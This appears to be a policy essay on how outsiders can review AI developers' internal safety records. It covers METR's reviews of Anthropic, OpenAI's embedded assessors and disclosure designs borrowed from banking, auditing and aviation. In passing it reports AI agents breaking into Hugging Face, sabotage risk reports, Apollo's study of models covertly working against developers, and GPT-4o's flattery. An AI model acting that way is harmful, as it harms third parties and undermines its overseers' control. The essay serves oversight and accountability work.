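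Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. METR thought the review was reasonable, given how sensitive the material was, and understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information. Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess Anthropic's redactions, which covered matters such as how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified.

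An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic corrected its report, so readers of the final texts can't see everything the reviewers caught.

### The 2026 reviews of Anthropic

METR partly solved this problem the following year. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and a revised text Anthropic sent on 3 March, then published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms Anthropic had dealt with, much as they could with a recorded dissent and its reply.

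METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had received for its earlier work that spring: a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In 2025 METR had judged whether Anthropic's redactions were fair, but in the May review it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the private material out of the public report.

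### One report on four companies

In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with that company on which private facts could become public, and then wrote a joint report. The companies had no right to approve the joint text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

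METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the concessions METR made to the companies. Any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

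METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this influenced its judgement. It held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. These choices were understandable in a first attempt, but they made it unlikely that embarrassing minor details would reach the public.

The exercise assessed each company over a period of time and wasn't tied to any release, so METR had no particular deployment decision to examine and no obvious reason to ask for approvals.

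### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published an outline of what outsiders should ask after such an incident and what access they might need. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total.

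The investigators had far more material than three people could read in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More time might have helped the investigators as much as more access.

METR published the result on 26 August under a title describing it as a brief investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". The investigators would have needed other documents to examine the human decisions before and after the attack.

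METR has also tested developers' monitoring systems from the inside. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses at Anthropic, and in October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. A reviewer with this kind of access could learn whether Merrow's filter worked, but not why the committee had asked for it.

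### METR's work inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR also had the results of informal polls that employees had answered on Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

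METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning about redactions. Anthropic let METR freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

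Anthropic described the aim of its redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a good argument for keeping research methods secret, but the redactions had a serious downside in this case. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have helped if they could have seen it.

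On the same day, METR published a review that shows how much reviewers can learn from the private version of a document. In August, Anthropic had written publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same Risk Report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

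Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess but left out its doubt. Merrow's second draft made a similar change, replacing "cannot rule out" with "does not reach". The omission mattered because METR concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. A reviewer would need the drafts to learn why Anthropic left the doubt out of the public version.

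Anthropic announced a separate and broader arrangement in mid-October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic has a good reason to exclude privileged papers, because sharing them could waive the privilege.

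Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, although METR is there by invitation.

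The METR agreement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR has similar publication rights and much more access. How far a favourable review can be trusted therefore depends partly on its tier, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one from the lowest tier.

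Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, which worries some of the experts Reuters cited. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an outside review of the August Risk Report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November the company announced narrower terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

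| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
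| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Saved models, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules, which include disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results, safety case documents and approved researchers | No public results on models that only staff use |
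| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms give the most detail on how staff can talk to an assessor. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

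The confirmation rule is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or may know little about the work she describes. But suppose Merrow had the same rules and the test lead wanted to tell Apollo about the second run. If she weren't on the approved list, Merrow would learn that she had approached Apollo. If she were on it, Apollo might ask Merrow to confirm something that only six or seven people knew, and the chair could easily guess who had mentioned it. Apollo might find the second run in the test records without her help, but it would have more trouble establishing independently that she had objected to the ruling.

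Sydney Von Arx, the Nightingale founder who complained that assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, according to Mowshowitz, who reproduced their statements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

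Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised OpenAI for approving the members of some research teams and for being able to withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

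OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Developers also have reason to worry about leaks from assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

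Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall far short of Altman's promise, but he called the four organisations good choices and was glad the work was happening. The assessments are useful technical studies, and an interpretability researcher at Goodfire probably doesn't need access to Slack for that work. A reviewer would need it to find out whether a test result had changed a release decision.

### Minutes and sign-off chains

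No outside reviewer is publicly known to have seen a safety committee's minutes or a complete sign-off chain at an AI developer. METR's published lists of what it was shown include evidence behind rulings, draft critiques, a survey form, private versions of reports and written answers to its questions. A reviewer may have read minutes without mentioning them, but this is unlikely in METR's own reviews because METR usually describes its sources in detail.

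METR's six employees at Anthropic probably have the best chance of reading records of internal deliberation and dissent. Anthropic's risk teams presumably handle the staff criticism of each Risk Report and know when the chief executive approved it, so reviewers with similar access may be able to see the criticism and the approval date. The day before the agreement became public, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

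By 23 November 2026, METR had listed no new publications since its two of 5 November, and OpenAI's four assessments were a week old. METR is examining this year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, separately from its study of Anthropic's research speed. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of that speed within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy. OpenAI and Transluce have so far said only that they intend to do a follow-on study at OpenAI, which would last about eight weeks and touch on release decisions.

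## Who should see the records, when and in what form

Banks, auditors, airlines and central banks also keep useful records that are too sensitive to publish immediately but shouldn't stay secret permanently. Each has rules about who may read them, how soon, and whether they see the originals or a summary. Most of these rules could apply to a file like Merrow's, and several proposals for AI developers already borrow from them.

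### Reading in confidence

Bank examiners have a form of reviewer-only access. They read a bank's loan files, committee papers and legal memos, then give the bank a rating that neither side may normally publish. This secrecy lets a bank admit a weakness without frightening its depositors. Under federal law, a bank that shows examiners privileged papers can still withhold those papers from everyone else.

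When supervisors' findings are confidential, outsiders may be unable to see that problems are going unfixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, along with letters that would normally have stayed secret. The Fed acknowledged that its examiners had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

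The case for this much secrecy is weaker at an AI developer, whose customers can't drain its funds in a day. But a reviewer with an examiner's powers would see both of Merrow's test runs, the four-to-one vote and the date of each approval. Only publishing the file might do more to expose an argument constructed after the decision.

The confidential reader could also be an employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and can see information the company wouldn't share with outsiders. The paper compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes safety committees and release gates. Governance audits cost the least, interfered least with releases and took longest to go out of date. An in-house reader also raises fewer legal problems,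 since a company doesn't normally waive privilege by showing a memo to a colleague who needs it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge concerns about independence and suggest that an internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists.

### Summaries without names

The Federal Reserve publishes minutes three weeks after each rate-setting meeting. They report that "several" or "most" participants held a view, without naming them. Readers learn the range of opinion, and participants can raise unusual ideas without having to defend them in public.

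An unnamed summary works better with 19 people than with five. It would protect Merrow's test lead from reporters but not from her managers, who would know whose view it was.

Whoever writes the summary chooses how strong the disagreement sounds. For example, "Members discussed the prompts used in the second run" would be accurate but hide the dissent. A summary is much more useful if it must include the vote, or if a reviewer who has read the originals confirms that it is fair.

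### Waiting eight years

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, to review how open its rate-setting committee should be. The Bank had been taping meetings to help staff write the minutes, then wiping the tapes. It accepted Warsh's recommendation to wait eight years and then publish transcripts of only the second day of each meeting, when members explain their votes.

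Outside members can serve at most two three-year terms, so any who spoke at a meeting will have left the committee before the public can read what they said. The Fed's delay is five years. A long delay protects people from being judged on half-formed ideas while they are in office, but still gives them a reason to prepare.

Eight years would be too long to keep AI deployment records closed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release about 26 more models before anyone could read the file on the first. Two years might be a better compromise, because by then the model would often be out of use but its lessons would still apply.

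A delay doesn't bind a court either, so if somebody sued Merrow in the first year, the judge could order it to produce the minutes long before the publication date.

Delayed release lets people check the reviewers as well as the company. If a reviewer reported in 2027 that Merrow had weighed all its evidence, readers in 2029 could look at the file and judge whether that was true.

### Twelve months to fix the problem

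After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and never publishes them if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within that time.

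A firm therefore has a strong reason to fix the problems inspectors find, and less reason to dispute every sentence of their report. In October 2011 the board used its power to publish criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a 2007 inspection, because the firm hadn't dealt with them adequately. Investors had relied on Deloitte's audits in the meantime without knowing about the criticisms.

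The same split could work for a release decision. At Merrow, an inspector might immediately publish the finding that the chief executive approved the model before staff finished the safety report, and privately criticise the committee for giving outvoted members no way to appeal. Merrow would then have a few months to create an appeal process. A full year would be too long, because a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release three more before the deadline.

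Some faults can't be repaired. For example, a developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. The public also never hears about the faults a company fixed, so it can't tell a careful company from one that makes a new mistake every year and corrects it in time.

Sarbanes-Oxley also offers AI reviewers a legal model. It keeps documents prepared for the board's inspections out of civil discovery, although people who sue can generally still get the firm's own working papers. The board is a private nonprofit corporation, so Congress has extended this kind of protection to a private body, which the banking law doesn't do. However, Congress set up the board and made it answerable to a regulator.

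### Opening the record after an accident

Airliners record everything the pilots say, and normally nobody listens to the recordings. After an accident, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) play the recording. American law forbids them to publish the audio, but they publish a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. People who sue can get the rest only if a judge examines it privately and decides that they couldn't otherwise have a fair trial. The aviation regulator doesn't use the recordings to penalise pilots.

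Pilots can therefore speak freely on ordinary flights, and the families of crash victims still learn what the crew knew. An AI developer could similarly keep the minutes, drafts and messages about each release confidential, and give them only to investigators after a serious incident.

The company would first have to keep the records. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, investigators lost the cockpit recording because the recorder kept only two hours of audio and nobody stopped it before it overwrote the accident. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. A developer that deletes internal chats after a month would have the same problem, since the harm from a model may appear long after its launch.

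Accidents are also harder to define in AI. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A sealed archive with the same trigger would have stayed shut. Some harms, such as GPT-4o's flattery, build up over many conversations, so there is no obvious moment to open the archive.

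Even where the trigger works, investigators would see only the files of releases that went wrong, with no others to compare them with.

### Publishing the dissent

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted along with the decision, and since November 2025 the minutes have included a short signed explanation from every member. The public sees the disagreement immediately, while the discussion behind it stays private. The Food and Drug Administration did something similar when it published the objections to the drug eteplirsen, though in much longer documents.

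Under this arrangement, Merrow's safety report would record the four-to-one vote and include the test lead's page with the chair's reply. Customers would learn in two pages that there was a second run and why the committee discounted it, which would inform them better than a long redacted file.

Publishing the test lead's objection would hurt her most, because her statement would be the first exhibit in any lawsuit over Merrow 4 and might lower the value of her own shares. A company could let objectors choose whether to publish, or publish their reasons without their names. It could also avoid having any dissent to publish by appointing agreeable people to the committee, and readers of a unanimous report couldn't tell that it had done so.

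### What the proposals for AI would give reviewers

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and describe what auditors may read at each. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access to decision-making | Rough cost | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Limited information on decisions about one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policy and documents |
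| 2 | Months at least | Decision records, unredacted safety cases, interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff don't follow |
| 3 | Several years | Any decision, as it happens, and continuous access to safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting |
| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception |

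Merrow would probably fail at level 2, because an auditor who read the decision records would find the run that staff had dropped from the final report. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 2 conclusion, auditors confirm that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". They couldn't write that without seeing who had approved what. But auditors at this level would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

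At the third level, auditors would review major decisions as people made them, so nobody could backdate an argument. But auditors who are present before the vote may come to share responsibility for the result.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several protections for companies, including the clean room, a closed environment that firms use in mergers to let a few people analyse sensitive papers without taking them away. The board and relevant executives would get the full audit report, staff could get a lightly redacted one, and the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

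The auditor's statement may be the most useful of these ideas. When Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, it left out its doubt about that figure. An auditor required to sign that sentence would have had to decide whether the omission was fair.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would instead give evaluators full editorial control over the public text. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and more than 100 others signed this open letter, published on 18 September, six days after Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives had endorsed having evaluators work inside their companies. It also calls for limits on non-disclosure agreements, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. Evaluators could speak directly to the board and one to one with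 employees. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would have limited time to do so.

That list leaves out two reasons a company would give for withholding a deliberation record, that it contains legal advice and that staff need to speak freely. Read literally, the list would let Merrow black out the test lead's name to protect her privacy, but not her argument. The letter covers companies' deployment and oversight practices but doesn't mention minutes, votes or objections, so it doesn't give an evaluator a clear claim to see them.

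Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors always need more access. They gave simulated auditors different amounts of query data, computing power and access to a model's internal workings, then identified which combinations did equally well. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who reported a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Auditors trying to detect lies by large language models gained most from the first hidden layer they could read, and much less from deeper access.

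This could make negotiations easier, because a company that won't open its model might offer more queries instead. The experiments used small models for two of the three tasks, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. They also didn't test documents or logs, though Goyal and colleagues say the method could include them. Computing power can probably be traded for documents on some questions but not others. With enough of it, a reviewer could rerun Merrow's biology test a hundred times and settle whether the model is over the threshold, but no number of runs would reveal whether the committee had already made up its mind.

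In October, a separate letter from about 400 scientists proposed that an international body keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

### The dispute over who controls publication

By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had accepted that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

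The companies worried about trade secrets, since evaluators who work inside one developer may later work inside a rival and could take methods worth billions of dollars with them. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Security is also a reasonable concern, since an evaluator's notes on a cyber model could help an attacker.

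Sending a company employee to observe a review and banning evaluators from working at two companies would both weaken the review. Employees would be unlikely to mention a buried test result in front of a colleague sent to observe. The ban would be less damaging, but there are few qualified evaluators, and they learn a lot by comparing developers.

Evaluators argued that nobody will believe a report that its subject could edit. Marc Warner heads Faculty, the firm Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator. He told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thought evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them.

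By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators already seemed to have changed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions. The agreements that followed in October and November mostly matched these positions.

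Someone who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can also reveal how risky a model is. This makes disclosure difficult for training methods, but less so for records of decisions. A rival would learn nothing useful from reading that Merrow's committee voted four to one on 9 March, or that the chief executive approved the release before the report was finished. A company that wants to withhold such facts should have to justify that on grounds of candour or legal risk, which need different remedies from those that protect trade secrets.

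### Reviewers who need the company's permission

Reviewer-only access depends on reviewers reporting what they find. But the developer usually chooses them, decides what they may see and can decline to invite them back.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the pressure outside investigators can face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their judgement in writing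 the report.

Money and careers can have the same effect. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff with the industry they examine. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) observes that the checklist in the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but none about whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One evaluator on a recent assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet could accurately answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous four years.

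He writes as an opponent of the arrangement, and METR had itself disclosed the job talks. A gap in a checklist doesn't prove anybody softened a finding. But the risk exists even where the law is strict. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former board staff it had hired. KPMG later paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after it received the lists.

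Dependence also makes honest reviews less valuable. In an invented example, half of all releases follow a sound process, and an independent reviewer gives a favourable verdict on 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others. A favourable verdict then raises the chance that the process was sound from 50 to 82 per cent. If the reviewer is anxious to be invited back, the figures might be 95 and 60 per cent, and the same verdict would raise the chance only to 61 per cent. A careful developer would lose from this, because its good report would persuade fewer people.

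Several remedies would reduce reviewers' dependence on the company. Reviewers could refuse payment from it, as METR does, or be paid from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and limits on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. In financial auditing the limit is typically 10 or 15 per cent. The open letter calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Standard terms would also help by addressing Mother Jones's objection that OpenAI could set different conditions for each of its four assessors.

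None of this gives a reviewer the right to come back. A company that dislikes a report can choose a different reviewer next year. Accounting firms can't replace the PCAOB, because they must accept its inspections to audit listed companies. Only a law, or a body outside the company's control that picks the reviewers, could prevent AI companies from replacing reviewers they dislike. Goyal and colleagues note that some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers.

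### Who checks the reviewers

Another objection is that the public has to trust what a confidential reader reports. Even an independent reviewer may misread the file, run out of time or accept a company's explanation too easily. Silicon Valley Bank's customers, for example, could not have known that its examiners were too patient.

A second reviewer could read the same records. The open letter asks companies to use several organisations and to let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from employees'. If two reviewers read Merrow's file and only one trusts the chair's answer about the hints, readers of their published conclusions learn that the question is unresolved without seeing the file.

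A separate body could also inspect the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend one modelled on the PCAOB that would approve auditors, examine their work and withdraw their credentials if they do it badly. At the third assurance level, it would receive the unredacted reports. The public would then have to trust this new body, but an overseer that doesn't hire out evaluators to developers has less to lose by being blunt.

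Reviewers can, on their own, list the records they requested, received and were refused, with dates, and explain which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. METR already does much of this. Readers can learn something from a statement such as "we asked for the committee's minutes and the company declined", even though it doesn't reveal what the minutes contain.

With these measures, reviewer-only access is still less trustworthy than publication, but it is a reasonable improvement on the present position, in which nobody outside a developer is known to have read such minutes. A company could still use a narrow review to suggest that outsiders have approved everything, so a reviewer who has seen only test results should state plainly that the review did not cover the release decision.

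### Publishing the whole file

The people who bear the risks of a release have a good claim to know how the company weighed them. Publication would let biologists and statisticians with no connection to any developer examine the evidence, and the company could no longer choose its critics. The eteplirsen file shows that making a dispute between experts public can be useful even if the dispute isn't resolved.

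However, some of the records would be dangerous to publish. Notes on how a model helped with laboratory work, or on a flaw in a browser, could assist the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Redaction can remove most of this material, but it takes time and lets the company decide much of what remains. The evidence on how disclosure affects candour is mixed, but immediate publication with names would put more pressure on staff than any arrangement researchers have studied at the Federal Reserve. Journalists and lawyers would also pick out the most alarming message from thousands, as they do with documents from lawsuits.

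A developer could publish an outline of the file without most of these risks. For Merrow, it would list two test runs and their dates, a vote of four to one, one written objection, a reply the next day, two approvals, and the date on which staff finished the report. It would contain no names, laboratory methods or legal advice. Readers would see that the approval came before the final report and could ask why. Staff could still arrange the dates to look good, and a plaintiff's lawyer would use the outline to decide which documents to request in discovery. But a company that published an outline for every release would also show how often its staff object and how often anything changes as a result, which readers could not learn from a single file.

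| Design | Detecting post hoc arguments | Protecting candour | Limiting legal exposure | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-only access | Strong, if reviewers see dated drafts and minutes | Fairly good, though managers can already read the file | Poor for privileged papers, unless Congress protects them | Conclusions only |
| Unattributed summary | Weak, because it usually omits drafts and dates | Good on a large committee, poor on one of five | Poor, because the originals stay open to discovery | Fair: shows the range of opinion |
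| Delayed release | Strong, but late | Good, and better with a longer delay | Poor, because a court can order earlier disclosure | Good, but too late to affect the release |
| Release if faults go unrepaired | Good, if inspectors read the decision records | Good, because most criticism concerns the process | Good, with a law like Sarbanes-Oxley | Limited to faults the company didn't fix |
| Release after an accident | Strong for releases that go wrong, none for the rest | Good for ordinary discussions | Fair, with a law like the one on cockpit recordings | Good, but only after the harm |
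| Published statement of dissent | Limited: shows what the objector knew and when | Poor for a named objector | Poor | Good and immediate, if anyone dissents |
| Immediate publication of the file | Strong, because anyone can check | Poor | Poor | Best, apart from redactions |
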